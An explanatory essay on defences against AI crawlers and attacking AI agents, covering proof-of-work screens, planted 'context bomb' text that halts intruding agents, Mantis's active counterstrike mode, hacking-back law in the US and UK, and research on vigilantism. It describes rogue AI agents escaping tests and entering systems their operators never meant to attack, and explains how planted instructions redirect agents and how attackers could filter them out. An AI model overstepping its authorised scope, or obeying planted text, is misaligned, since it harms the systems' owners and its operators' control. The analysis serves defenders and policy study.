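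The programmer Xe Iaso wrote Anubis in the same month, after Amazon's crawler had overwhelmed a server. Anubis screens visitors rather than trapping them. Before showing a page, it makes the visitor's browser solve a small mathematical puzzle. The browser tries one number after another until a standard calculation gives a result that begins with enough zeros. This is called proof of work, because finding the number takes effort while checking it takes almost none. A browser that solves the puzzle receives a cookie, a small file that lets its later requests through for about a week by default. A reader therefore waits briefly once, while a crawler that discards its cookies has to solve the puzzle repeatedly.

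AI Labyrinth has the widest potential reach because Cloudflare offers it even to customers who pay nothing, but each customer has to switch it on. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on newly registered sites, and in 2026 it was moving to cut crawlers off, according to *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. Anubis spread first among open-source software projects, which host large amounts of code on small budgets. By the end of 2025 its users included the desktop project GNOME, the video software project FFmpeg, the Linux kernel archives and the UN agency UNESCO. Nepenthes has attracted publicity but few known users, probably because few organisations want to risk their place in search results.

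GNOME's early experience suggests why administrators accept the drawbacks. In two and a half hours, its server received about 81,000 requests, and only about 3 per cent passed the puzzle. Most of the rest probably came from bots, though some may have come from people whose browsers could not run the puzzle or who gave up waiting.

These defences can also inconvenience ordinary visitors. Anubis needs JavaScript, the language in which web pages run programs, and some people switch it off for privacy or use simple browsers that lack it. The wait is usually a few seconds, but users of older phones have reported waits of a minute or more. In the documentation, Iaso calls the program a drastic response that may keep out useful bots such as the Internet Archive's, unless the site owner adds them to a list of exceptions. AI Labyrinth has almost no effect on human readers, because they never see it.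 Whether a lawful crawler encounters it depends on how well Cloudflare recognises misconduct, and site owners have to rely on the company's judgement.

All three tools act on the site owner's own pages, so they fall well short of hacking back. But feeding a crawler nonsense to damage a model goes beyond keeping the crawler out, and is closer to punishment than to defence.

### Guardrails, adaptation and harmless visitors

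Soon after the July study, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected in *Prompt Injections for Defense* (2026) that context bombs work only on agents that have guardrails, and that more attackers will run models of their own that have none. Criminals are already interested in such models. Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* cites a report by the security firm Sophos on a ransomware group's leaked chats, which promoted an uncensored version of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

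Tracebit's own tests in September partly support this. The July texts failed against an "abliterated" version of a small Qwen model, altered to make refusals less likely, but they also failed against the original, so the alteration cannot explain the failure. The texts targeted checks that a hosting company runs around a model, and a downloaded copy of the model does not include them.

However, planted text can also work without making the model refuse. Tracebit next tried a forged instruction telling the agent to halt, which stopped both versions in initial tests, even though the altered model had standing orders to treat its operator as its sole authority. Mantis and most of the October traps do not need guardrails either. Schneier's point therefore counts against the July method but not against planted text in general.

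Removing a model's guardrails may also make it less effective at attacking. In 82 runs, the altered versions gained administrator access 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.5 per cent for the original. Tracebit warns that the set-ups differed in other ways, so the alteration may not be the cause. The result also covers only one small model, and a larger one might not lose as much ability.

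The more serious problem is that attackers can adapt. One reader of Schneier's blog expected context bombs to be short-lived, because attackers would find the text in their logs and filter it out. People who write such filters can also read the texts that Tracebit publishes. There is some evidence that filtering can work. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that planted text could take over a security-testing agent in all 14 variants they tried. They then added four layers of protection, which reduced the success rate to zero with hardly any false alarms or delay. An attacker with the same skills could protect a malicious agent in the same way.

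Their result covers only one agent and attacks the researchers had devised themselves, so a new text might still get through. Some traps are much harder to filter. A context bomb is out of place in a password store, but a false security report looks like the documents an intruder is searching for. An agent would miss real information if it ignored all such documents, and lose time if it checked each one. Even a failed trap can raise the alarm if it sits in a decoy. In July, no agent in an account with a context bomb completed an attack route without setting off an alert. When the trap fails, the defender gets a warning but the attack continues, leaving only the few minutes that ordinary decoys provide.

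The code-hosting site Codeberg reported in August 2025 that AI crawlers could now solve the Anubis puzzle. In the same month, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated that a crawler operator could solve enough puzzles for every site using Anubis in about six minutes, at practically no cost. A harder puzzle would slow down people with old phones before it slowed down a company with a data centre. Anubis still stops crawlers whose operators have not adapted, which may be enough for a small site, but it offers little protection against a determined operator.

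Traps can also stop harmless agents, such as those a company uses to maintain its own systems, and leave a repair half done. Tracebit suggests choosing texts that affect models the company does not use itself. It also argues that an intruder is likely to open every password it can find, while a maintenance agent normally looks up only the one it needs. The second argument is stronger, because an attacker may well use the same model as the victim, as the spies of 2025 did when they ran their campaign on Claude Code. In that case, any text that stops the attacker's agent will also stop the company's.

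Mantis sends its planted text only after an agent exploits a decoy, which is taken as proof of bad intent. This protects harmless visitors better, since an agent that merely looks around never receives the text. But exploiting a decoy shows only what the agent did, not whether its operator wanted it. A rogue agent that has escaped from a test would set off the trap just as a criminal's agent would, and so would an authorised tester's agent if nobody had told it about the decoy. The tester would lose a few hours and some money in the passive mode, but in the active mode the company would have broken into the computer of someone it hired.

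## Whether a victim may strike back: the argument and the law

In its active mode, Mantis breaks into the computer that an attacking agent is working from. People who defend hacking back accept that this is a break-in but think that a victim can be justified in carrying it out. Their argument has four premises:

1. The state is not protecting the victim.
2. A person whom the state leaves unprotected may defend themselves.
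3. A counterstrike would stop the harm.
4. The victim can keep the harm to other people small.

A victim who strikes back needs to find the right machine and predict the damage, or the counterstrike may fail or harm other people. These questions matter only if the state has really left the victim unprotected and that gives the victim a right to act.

The philosopher Patrick Lin examined both points in *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016). He took no side there, but mostly built the case for hacking back because the case against was already familiar. In two surveys he cites, fewer than 20 per cent of respondents were in favour. But in *Should Washington Allow Companies to Strike Back Against Hackers?* (Lin and Roff), Lin argued that firms may be morally justified in striking back even where the law forbids it, while Heather Roff, a scholar of international studies, opposed allowing it.

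### A state that does not protect

Lin starts from the social contract, the idea that people give up the private use of force in return for collective security. On this view, if the state fails to protect people from a particular threat, some of the power to use force may return to them, though the contract as a whole survives. In 2016 Lin pointed to major breaches that had led to few arrests, and to an FBI official who said the bureau often advised ransomware victims to pay.

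Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the US National Security Agency, made a similar point about staffing in *The Hackback Debate* (Baker, Kerr and Volokh), which brings together two exchanges from a legal blog. He doubted that the government had enough skilled people to watch for intruders inside the networks of the 500 largest American companies. Many companies would not want them there anyway. He proposed letting victims hire their own investigators, with the government setting rules and disciplining those who broke them.

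The events of 2026 support the premise for the first hours of an attack, when no police force or court could act in time. The premise is weaker over days or weeks, because a victim can ask a judge for help. According to Aspen Digital, Microsoft obtained a court order in 2020 against Trickbot, a large malware operation, and used it to disable the internet addresses of Trickbot's command servers. A small firm doesn't have Microsoft's lawyers, but if it strikes back a month after an attack, it still has to explain why it didn't go to court.

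The premise also fits malicious agents better than rogue ones. Lin's evidence concerns hackers who are hard to identify and whom nobody arrests. The developer of a rogue agent is usually a company that a victim can identify and then contact, report or sue. The lack of a rule on test environments does not put that company beyond the reach of the courts, as a fugitive hacker may be.

Hoffman and Nyikos (2018) argue in *Governing Private Sector Self-Help in Cyberspace* that self-help is not a return to lawlessness, since states have always left part of the burden of security to private people and set limits on how they carry it. But they would allow the more assertive measures only to victims who had taken basic precautions. That condition would exclude many victims of today's AI attack tools, which according to CISA exploit the same weaknesses as before. Lin is uneasy about such reasoning because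 it can turn into blaming the victim. Still, it seems reasonable to require a firm to secure its own systems before it breaks into someone else's.

### Self-defence against a distant machine

The general claim that people may defend themselves when the state does not protect them is hard to dispute. Lin observes that someone in a fistfight may hit back even when the police are a minute away, because a lot of harm can happen in that minute. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, adds in the debate with Kerr that American law has never treated the defence of property as vigilantism. The law bars people from punishing an attacker but lets them use reasonable force to stop an attack that is happening or about to happen.

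Most of the limits on this right become an issue when the target is a remote computer. One limit is that force must be necessary. A householder who meets a burglar on the stairs may have no safe way out, but a company can usually end an intrusion by closing the stolen account or disconnecting the affected system. The company can take these steps on its own systems without harming anyone else, so it seldom needs to attack the remote server. A flood of traffic is an exception, because the attacker wants the website offline and disconnecting it has the same result.

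Force also has to be proportionate, and the defence of property generally doesn't justify lethal force. Volokh raises the possibility that the attacking computer is a hijacked machine in a hospital or an emergency call centre. Switching it off could kill someone, and the victim, who can't see the machine as they could see a burglar, may have no way of knowing what else it does.

A rogue agent's lack of intent does not by itself rule out self-defence. Lin gives the example of a person whom criminals have forced to commit an armed robbery. The police may use force against this person without first establishing criminal intent, because the danger to others is the same either way. By this reasoning, a victim may stop an agent without knowing whether anyone intended the attack.

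Intent still affects how much force is reasonable. Lin says a householder has no compelling reason to use force against a child who wandered in without knowing better, which is one objection to automatic booby traps. Lin sets this objection aside for computers, arguing that children and other innocent visitors don't penetrate a company's defences unwittingly. That was a fair assumption in 2016, but in 2026 Anthropic's models entered the systems of real companies that their operator had not meant them to attack. If a call to the operator would end the attack, a counterstrike is not the least harmful way to stop it.

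### Stolen goods, nuisances and guards

Self-defence is a weak justification once an intruder has left with the data, so supporters of hacking back also appeal to the right to recover stolen goods. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former computer-crime prosecutor, replies in the debate with Baker that this right is narrower than people think. Owners can't break into someone else's house to take back their own property. Defendants who have done so commonly admit to trespass and contest only the more serious charge of burglary. The remote server is like the house, and it often belongs to someone who doesn't know about the theft.

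Recovery by force makes even less sense when a rogue agent took the data. The developer has no use for a stranger's customer records and good reason to delete them when asked. The victim needs a reliable account of what the agent took and where the copies went. The developer's logs are the best source for that, and a break-in might damage them.

The common law also lets people abate a nuisance by removing something on a neighbour's property that is harming their own. They may cut back overhanging branches, for instance, and in an emergency may enter the neighbour's land to stop the harm. This analogy suits a rogue agent better than the others because a nuisance doesn't depend on bad intent. Lin makes a similar comparison with public health, and suggests that someone attacked by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control) might install security updates on the infected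 machines, much as a health authority might treat or quarantine patients against their will.

But a person entering a neighbour's land to abate a nuisance normally has to give notice first, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. With a rogue agent, giving notice would probably solve the problem. The analogy also holds only if the person can see what they are removing, as a neighbour can when telling a branch from a water pipe. A company looking at a distant server may not know which programs belong to the agent and which to other customers, and even a well-meant update can stop a machine from working. Lin's answer is that owners of infected computers share the blame for neglecting them, but this is less convincing when the owner is a cloud company whose customer lost a password.

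The last comparison is with private guards. Banks hire them, so perhaps companies could hire specialists to strike back. A guard may lack the police's powers but can act at once, and a professional is less likely to make mistakes than an angry victim. Lin questions whether a right of self-defence can pass to a contractor at all, and whether a firm that makes money from attacks has a reason to end them.

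A more basic difficulty is that a guard protects only the client's premises. A bank's contract with a security firm allows guards to remove people from the bank, but gives them no right to search a house across town. The analogy therefore supports hiring people, or AI agents, to watch one's own network, but not to act outside it. It also doesn't help much against a rogue agent, which a guard cannot arrest or frighten.

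### What US law forbids

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act poses two main obstacles to a counterstrike. It forbids obtaining information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by knowingly sending a program, information, code or command. Someone who breaks in and causes damage unintentionally can also be liable. Damage means any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, so deleting or encrypting a single file is enough. The act covers practically every computer on the internet, including machines abroad that affect US commerce.

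Aspen Digital notes that courts have read "access" very broadly. A good motive may not protect a victim who strikes back, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person's purpose in accessing a computer does not determine whether the access was authorised.

In 2012 Baker argued that the act allows victims to do more than most lawyers think. The act never defines "authorisation", and courts normally resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Baker reasoned that trespass law doesn't depend on ownership alone, since it sometimes recognises other people's right to enter. A company following its stolen data might have such a right, and therefore a kind of authorisation. If the attacker had routed the theft through a third party's computer, Baker thought the company's entry would reduce the owner's privacy only a little further, since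 the attacker was already using the machine freely.

Kerr answered that the act protects computers, and that a right in data does not give anyone a right to enter the computer that holds it. Rescuers and police officers have no general exemption from trespass and have to prove a particular defence, such as necessity or a valid warrant. Baker objected that the necessity defence is too uncertain for any company to rely on. Kerr agreed that it was uncertain but thought this did not change what the law is.

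Kerr's reading is the safer guide. Baker's would also be hard to limit to victims of crime, since a former business partner with a claim to a file on someone else's laptop could use the same argument. Baker's argument works better as a reason to change the law, and the two later came closer on that question. According to Baker's *Hackback Debates*, Kerr thought a tailored amendment worth considering, and Baker accepted that private parties should mainly collect evidence and not seek retribution. They also agreed that companies can act under the authority of a law enforcement agency that works with them.

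Volokh argued instead from traditional defences. The federal assault statute does not mention self-defence, yet federal courts allow it because Congress legislates against a background of such defences. Volokh saw no reason why the defence of property should not apply to computer crimes in the same way. Kerr replied that, under a 2006 Supreme Court decision, a defence exists only if Congress would have wanted it for the offence in question. When Congress passed the computer act in 1986, it exempted law enforcement and intelligence agencies but not victims. Kerr had also found only about 30 federal cases that discussed the defence of property, nearly all about physical assault.

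Volokh thought such cases were rare because federal prosecutors seldom charge someone for punching a thief. Both lawyers acknowledged that no court had decided the question for computers, and Volokh accepted that there might be good policy reasons for a ban. So even on the more generous view, a victim has no advance permission to strike back, only an argument to make at trial. That argument would cover only an attack in progress or about to begin.

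One likely reason there has been no test case is that attackers rarely come forward as victims of a counterstrike. Nobody did after Google's response in 2009. Lin adds that governments need industry's cooperation and may prefer to ignore such counterstrikes. Companies that hacked back have therefore run a smaller risk than the statute suggests. Striking back at a rogue agent is riskier, because the damaged server may belong to an AI developer or cloud provider that has no reason to hide its ownership and has lawyers ready to sue.

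### What the 2015 act allows

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorises a company to monitor its own systems and to operate a "defensive measure" on them, or on another organisation's systems with written consent. The term covers any action or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat. It excludes measures that destroy, disable, substantially harm or give unauthorised access to the systems or data of anyone who has not consented. A company can therefore rely on the act to run decoys in its own network, but not to enter an attacker's server.

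The act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025. It then lapsed twice, first until 12 November 2025 and again for several days after 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026*, 2026). The renewal that followed did not change the act's substance (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). The latest extension came in a stopgap funding bill (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

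A long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law has support from both parties but has been stuck in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible committee, would accept a long-term renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill, arguing that AI had shortened the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use in an attack. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that only the House version of the bill contains the extension.

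If the information-sharing act lapsed again, companies would lose a clear authorisation for their traps, but the traps would not become illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not stop an owner from placing fake files on its own server. Companies that share warnings would lose more, including their protection from lawsuits under antitrust and other laws. But Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that exchange such warnings, told Roll Call that uncertainty about the information-sharing act had not changed sharing much, though it may have discouraged newcomers. He also wanted Congress to update the act's definitions for AI.

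### The British statute

Unlike its American counterpart, the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 defines unauthorised access. Access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that kind of access to the program or data and has no consent from someone who is. This definition leaves little room for Baker's broad reading of authorisation. A victim might still claim to be entitled to control access to its own stolen file, but that claim would not extend to anything else on the server.

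A person commits a second offence by doing an unauthorised act with intent to impair the working of a computer or program, or while reckless about whether the act will do so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Causing an act counts as doing it, so a defender who gets an agent to damage a machine can commit the offence without connecting to that machine. The statute has no exception for victims of hacking.

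Both countries have joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty meant to align national laws on computer crime. The convention targets access "without right", and Baker took this wording as a further sign that a victim could claim a right to pursue its data. But a company that strikes a server abroad must comply with the law there as well as at home, and Baker later conceded that foreign law was an especially difficult problem for hacking back.

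### Three acts under these laws

The first case is a company that plants text in its own decoy to make an intruding agent refuse to continue. Aspen Digital considers decoys permissible under US law as long as they stay within the company's own systems. The planted text fits that description fairly well, because the company does not enter another computer and the agent fetches the text uninvited. The text also looks like a defensive measure under the 2015 act.

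A prosecutor could object that the company knowingly sent "information" that impaired a program, since a halted agent no longer works as its operator intended. A prosecutor could argue similarly under the British offence, because the company means to stop the program and the operator has not agreed to it. It would be odd to punish someone for text that only a trespasser would read, and a court would probably look for a way to avoid doing so. But the legal risk grows with the effect of the text. Mantis's active mode leads to unauthorised access and is very likely illegal in both countries.

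If the company wants to trace stolen data, it may study its own records and look at what the thief has published. A beacon that sends back information from an outside computer is much riskier, and Aspen Digital classes it as likely impermissible. The company could argue that it accessed nothing, because the thief took the beacon and the company sent it no further commands. This argument is stronger for a beacon that only reports the file's location than for one that records keystrokes or takes screenshots. Logging in to the server where the data ended up is clearly unauthorised access.

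The clearest case is disabling the server that the agent runs from, because this impairs a computer without its owner's consent. Both statutes forbid that, and the 2015 act excludes it from the definition of a defensive measure. In the United States, the company could try Volokh's defence of property, or necessity, if the attack was still going on and nothing milder would have worked. Either defence would be weak if the server's host would have suspended the agent on request.

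Some people who have taken such steps never thought about the law. In a comment on Schneier's *On Hacking Back* (2025), one reader recalled breaking into the router of a botnet's control machine and crashing it, and said they had never considered that this might be illegal. The reader believed that no police force would have acted. Another asked what would have happened if a disabled machine had been running a vital hospital system. The stories cannot be checked, but the first reader's reasoning follows the premises closely. That reader described the router's owner, who may have had no part in the attack, only as someone with poor security.

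### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act

In 2015 a congressional advisory commission on China recommended that Congress consider changing US law to let hacked companies enter other networks to recover, erase or alter stolen data. Representatives Tom Graves, a Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, introduced the first bill to change the law, the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, in October 2017. Graves reintroduced it in June 2019 with another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer.

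The bill would have amended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to exempt beacons that identify the source of an intrusion, provided that they did not destroy data, impair the attacker's system or leave a hidden way in. It would also have given the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion" a defence to criminal charges for entering the attacker's computer. The defence would have applied only if the victim was gathering information to identify the attacker for the authorities, disrupt a continuing attack on its own network, or study the attacker's methods.

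Before acting, the victim had to notify the National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force, which the FBI leads, and wait for the FBI to acknowledge the notice. The notice had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the steps planned to preserve evidence and protect other people's computers. Acknowledgement did not mean that the FBI approved the plan, but a victim could ask for its opinion under a voluntary pilot scheme.

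It remained illegal for the victim to intentionally destroy other people's data, recklessly cause injury or financial loss, endanger public health or safety, or interfere with certain government computers. The victim also could not intentionally break into an intermediary's computer, meaning one that the attacker used but did not own or mainly control. The defence did not apply to civil claims, so an American could still sue a victim who entered their computer. Congress also could not excuse anyone from foreign law, and the bill urged defenders to take extreme care not to break it.

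Of the three acts, tracing would have benefited most from the bill. A beacon in a decoy file would have become lawful if it met the bill's conditions. The bill would have changed little for planted text that only halts an agent, since this was probably legal already. Disabling the agent's server would have remained risky. The bill allowed some disruption of a continuing attack, but agents often run on hijacked machines, which the bill kept off limits.

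The sponsors came from both parties, and the idea's defenders included Baker, who had argued for years that victims should be able to investigate at their own expense. Beacons had wider support. Hoffman and Nyikos counted them among the relatively low-risk measures that governments should permit, but wanted a firm ban on destructive counterattacks. Some senior security officials opposed the idea. Admiral Michael Rogers, who then led the National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command, warned Congress against it in 2017, comparing it to putting more gunfighters on the streets of the Wild West.

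Neither bill received a committee vote. Graves left Congress in 2020, and a Senate proposal the following year was only for a study of the subject. Congress gave no formal reason for letting the bills die, but their design probably appealed to too few people. Critics feared mistaken targets and retaliation, and the defence would not have protected a cautious company from lawsuits, foreign prosecutors or the consequences of a mistake about who owned a server.

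The bill would also have been poorly suited to intrusions by AI agents. A victim with less than three hours to act could have spent much of that time waiting for the FBI's acknowledgement, and might have had trouble showing that such a short intrusion was "persistent". The bill defined an attacker as the person or entity that is the source of the intrusion, and did not require intent. A company hit by one of the 2026 tests could therefore have claimed a defence to criminal charges for entering the developer's computers, though an American developer could then have sued it.

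## When people enforce rules themselves: research on vigilantism

Congress never passed the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, so an American company that enters an attacker's computer still risks prosecution. Victims may do it anyway, because people in many countries punish suspected criminals themselves even though the law forbids it. Social scientists have studied who approves of such punishment, who takes part and what makes people stop. Most of their evidence concerns theft and violence in places with poor policing, where the people studied differ in obvious ways from a software company or a lone hacker.

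### What counts as vigilantism

In 1996 the criminologist Les Johnston proposed six conditions that an act must meet to count as vigilantism. The table applies them to a company that breaks into a criminal's server to delete stolen files, an anonymous hacker who disables insecure devices before criminals can hijack them, and a program that attacks other machines without a person ordering it to.

| Johnston's condition | Company | Anonymous hacker | Program |
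|---|---|---|---|
| Participants plan the act | Yes | Yes | Only if its author did |
| They are private citizens who volunteer | Doubtful, since staff follow orders | Yes | No |
| They act independently of the state, as a social movement | Independently, but not as a movement | Independently, but often alone | No |
| They use or threaten force | Only if damage to data counts | Only if damage to devices counts | Only if such damage counts |
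| They respond to a real or suspected breach of established rules | Yes | Yes, though the devices' owners may have broken none | Only as far as its author intended |
| They aim to make themselves and others secure | Mainly itself | Yes | Only as far as its author intended |

None of the three clearly meets all six conditions. The hacker comes closest and would qualify if acting as part of a group, provided that wrecking a device counts as a use of force. A program can't volunteer, but its author may be a vigilante who uses the program as a tool. If a company's defensive agent pursues an intruder without orders, nobody planned the act, so Johnston's definition fits neither the agent nor the company.

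The condition about social movements fits frontier communities that banded together to keep order, which are rare today. Other scholars define vigilantism differently. *State Absenteeism* (Angell 2025) mentions a 1985 definition that requires the act to be spontaneous, the opposite of what Johnston requires, and another that covers almost any one-sided aggression over a grievance.

In *The Politics of Vigilantism* (2021), the political scientist Regina Bateson drops most of the conditions and defines vigilantism as "the extralegal prevention, investigation, or punishment of offenses". This covers the hacker and also the company, even if the company only looks around the criminal's server, because investigation counts. It excludes site owners who trap crawlers on their own pages and AI providers that close accounts under their terms of service, as long as they stay within the law.

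Bateson's definition fits computer cases better because it requires neither a crowd nor physical force. But it makes vigilantism depend on what the law prohibits. If Congress had passed the 2017 bill, some companies that entered an attacker's machine would no longer have counted as vigilantes, even if they did exactly the same things. The definition also covers much milder acts than the beatings and killings that researchers have mainly asked about. People who would never join a mob might still be willing to log in to a thief's server.

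### Who approves

Amy Nivette, a sociologist at Utrecht University, published a study in 2016 of public support for killing suspected criminals outside the law. She used a 2012 survey covering 323 provinces in 18 Latin American countries. The most reliable predictors of support were a belief that state institutions lacked legitimacy (an accepted right to act), having been a victim of crime, and a general preference for harsh punishment. The local murder rate, an objective measure of danger, was linked to support only in certain situations.

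Respondents' opinion of the state therefore predicted their support for vigilantism more consistently than the danger around them did. But a survey taken at one time can't show which opinion came first. Someone who wants harsh punishment may think badly of the courts for being lenient.

An experiment can separate the two by changing one fact and keeping the rest the same. Nicole Haas and Jan de Keijser describe one in the RCMP's *Taking matters into your own hands*, a summary of a 2014 article written with Gerben Bruinsma. They gave 385 Dutch train passengers a story about Ann, a shop owner who sends the police a video of a suspected shoplifter. In some versions, an officer visits the shop, promises more frequent surveillance and gives Ann a number where she can always reach him. In others, Ann hears nothing, and when she asks, the police say they have no time. The customer later returns,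 steals a T-shirt and escapes. The next day, Ann meets the thief in town and attacks her, giving her either a black eye or a broken jaw, depending on the version.

Support for Ann averaged 2.73 on a scale from one to five, so readers leaned slightly against her. Most agreed that she should have looked for another solution. Yet 74 per cent said they understood her behaviour, and fewer than 12 per cent pitied the woman she had beaten. Readers supported Ann less if they had more confidence in the police in general, if the police in the story had been responsive, or if Ann had been more violent.

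The police arrested no one in either version, but readers supported Ann less when the police took her report seriously. This suggests that an agency can affect how the public sees a company that hacks back, even if the agency could not have stopped the original attack. A victim who reported an intrusion and got no answer would probably receive more sympathy than one who never reported it. But the readers were judging a person they could picture, over a stolen T-shirt. They might be less forgiving of a corporation, or more forgiving of damage to a server than of a broken jaw.

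Haas and her colleagues earlier ran a larger experiment with 1,930 members of a Dutch household panel. They varied the original crime and the court's sentence for it, and measured participants' confidence in the justice system a month later. The facts of the case affected support for vigilantism more than this confidence did. People may therefore approve of a particular act of vigilantism even in a country with trusted courts, and will not approve of every such act just because they distrust the authorities.

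### Who takes part

People can approve of vigilantism without taking any risk themselves. *Taking the Law into Our Hands*, a study of trust and vigilante justice, includes a game in which players risked real money to confront a mock thief. They were more willing to do so when their neighbours were likely to help and the police were unlikely to step in. The likelihood of help also mattered more when players distrusted the police. A lone victim of a cyberattack may have no such help, even when the police are unlikely to act.

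Angell studied killings by crowds in 325 Guatemalan municipalities from 2004 to 2017. About 5 per cent of municipalities had at least one in a given year. In Angell's statistical model, which controls for factors such as crime, population and distance from the capital, going from no police station to one per 10,000 people lowered the predicted probability of a killing by 4.6 percentage points, to nearly zero. Neither massacres during the civil war nor a killing in the previous year significantly predicted later killings. People seem to have been responding to present conditions rather than simply following a local habit.

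The difference in the raw data is much smaller. Killings occurred in 6 per cent of the yearly observations of municipalities without a police station and 5 per cent of those with at least one. Eighteen municipalities got their first station during the period. Five had killings before it opened and none afterwards, four had killings after it opened, and the other nine had none. The number of stations per person may matter more than having any, as the model implies, but the government did not place stations at random, so some other difference between the municipalities could explain part of the result.

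A field experiment in South Africa gives better evidence of cause and effect. *How the State Discourages Vigilantism* (Wilke, 2025) reports that mob violence against suspects kills an average of two people a day there. An earlier version of the study, *How Does the State Replace the Community?* (Wilke, 2023), gives the detailed results. Wilke worked with a non-profit organisation in a township where street names are rare and house numbers may be out of order. More than half of the residents without an alarm thought the police would take over two hours to reach an emergency, or would never come.

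Wilke randomly assigned alarms to 100 of 250 households. Pressing the button sent the owner's name, telephone number and location to officers at the local station, which also kept those details on file. Interviewers returned after one month and again after eight. They asked whether, if neighbours caught a suspect, people would hand the suspect over, let others carry out the beating, or join in. Wilke did not ask whether people had actually joined a mob, because their answers could have incriminated them.

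After a month, willingness to join in vigilantism averaged 0.24 on a scale from zero to one in the group without alarms, and was about 0.08 lower in the group with them. After eight months the overall difference had almost disappeared. A difference of about 0.10 remained only in households where, before the experiment, the woman interviewed had not expected the police to arrest vigilantes. The alarm group was still more willing to rely on the police at the end.

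The alarm could have made owners expect better help from the police, or made them worry that officers who knew their names and homes could identify them in a mob. To find out which, interviewers read some respondents a news article about the police pursuing vigilantes and others one about the police pursuing people who attack women and children. Some heard both and some neither. Among 244 people who had not expected vigilantes to face arrest, the article about vigilantes lowered willingness to take part by about 0.08. The article about attacks on women and children raised the share who believed that the police did everything they could against crime by 12 percentage points, from 23 per cent, but had no effect on willingness to join a mob.

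Wilke concludes that fear of prison explains the effect better than satisfaction with the police. The evidence comes from a subgroup that Wilke had planned in advance to examine, and it concerns stated intentions. It also differs from the Dutch result, where better police service reduced support for Ann. Both results could hold if good policing affects how people judge vigilantes and the risk of prison affects whether people become vigilantes themselves.

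Guatemala fits this account less well. In a separate data set that Angell examined, the police almost never arrested members of the crowd and almost always arrested the suspect. Police presence therefore probably didn't deter people through the threat of arrest, but officers did often prevent the violence from starting or getting worse. This kind of policing has no close equivalent on the internet, where an officer can't stand between a company and the server it is attacking. The nearest equivalent is a hosting company suspending the original attacker's machine before the victim tries to disable it. Otherwise the authorities must rely mainly on the threat of punishment afterwards.

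### When the punished can hit back

A company that strikes at a hacker may provoke another attack, whereas a mob can usually overpower a thief. According to Wilke, South African mobs rarely go after people stronger than themselves, such as heavily armed drug dealers. Nikiforakis studied the effect of possible revenge in a laboratory in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (2008). An earlier draft, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), contains the rules of the game.

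Four players each receive 20 units of money per round and decide how much to put into a shared project. Every unit in the project pays 0.4 units to each of the four, whoever contributed it. A player's income in a round is therefore:

20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions

Each player earns 32 units if everyone contributes everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Each player earns more by contributing less, but the group loses 0.6 units for every unit a player keeps.

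After seeing the contributions, players can pay to reduce each other's income. One punishment point costs one unit and takes away 10 per cent of the target's income from the project stage. Larger punishments cost more per point. In earlier experiments that ended after this punishment stage, punishment raised contributions considerably. Nikiforakis added a final stage in which players learned who had punished them and could pay to punish that person in return. Players' identifying numbers changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation for revenge.

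Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. In the draft's sessions with changing groups, just over half of those who retaliated gave back exactly as many points as they had received, and 13 per cent gave back more. The retaliation made cooperative players less willing to punish low contributors. Cooperation broke down, and groups ended up with less money than groups that could not punish at all, because punishment and retaliation had also cost them money.

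Enforcing rules against malicious agents has a similar structure. The company that disrupts an attacker bears the cost and risks revenge, while all of the attacker's other potential victims benefit, so most companies would prefer that someone else do it. However, the game was artificial. Students played it for an average of less than £20, and everyone could see exactly who had done what. On the internet, victims often don't know whom to strike, and an attacker often cannot tell who has struck back.

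People who have not suffered the wrong themselves are also wary of revenge. Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014), in *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, found that outsiders were much less willing to punish selfish players if those players could punish them in return. Strangely, selfish behaviour did not become more common as a result. So losing would-be enforcers does not always lead to more wrongdoing, at least when people meet only once.

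### Programs that punish or repair strangers' machines

An early example of self-help on the internet was Welchia, a computer worm meant to do good. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. About a week later, Welchia began entering computers through the same flaw. It removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's fix for the flaw and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had included a notice that it would delete itself in 2004.

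Welchia's search for more computers created so much traffic that it slowed or blocked whole networks. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps's internal network and Air Canada's check-in systems, and in September it interrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. Its author seems to have wanted to repair computers and had no evident quarrel with these organisations. But the program did not check whether a machine's owner wanted the repair or whether a restart would cause problems at that moment, and nobody was supervising it closely enough to slow it down when it caused trouble.

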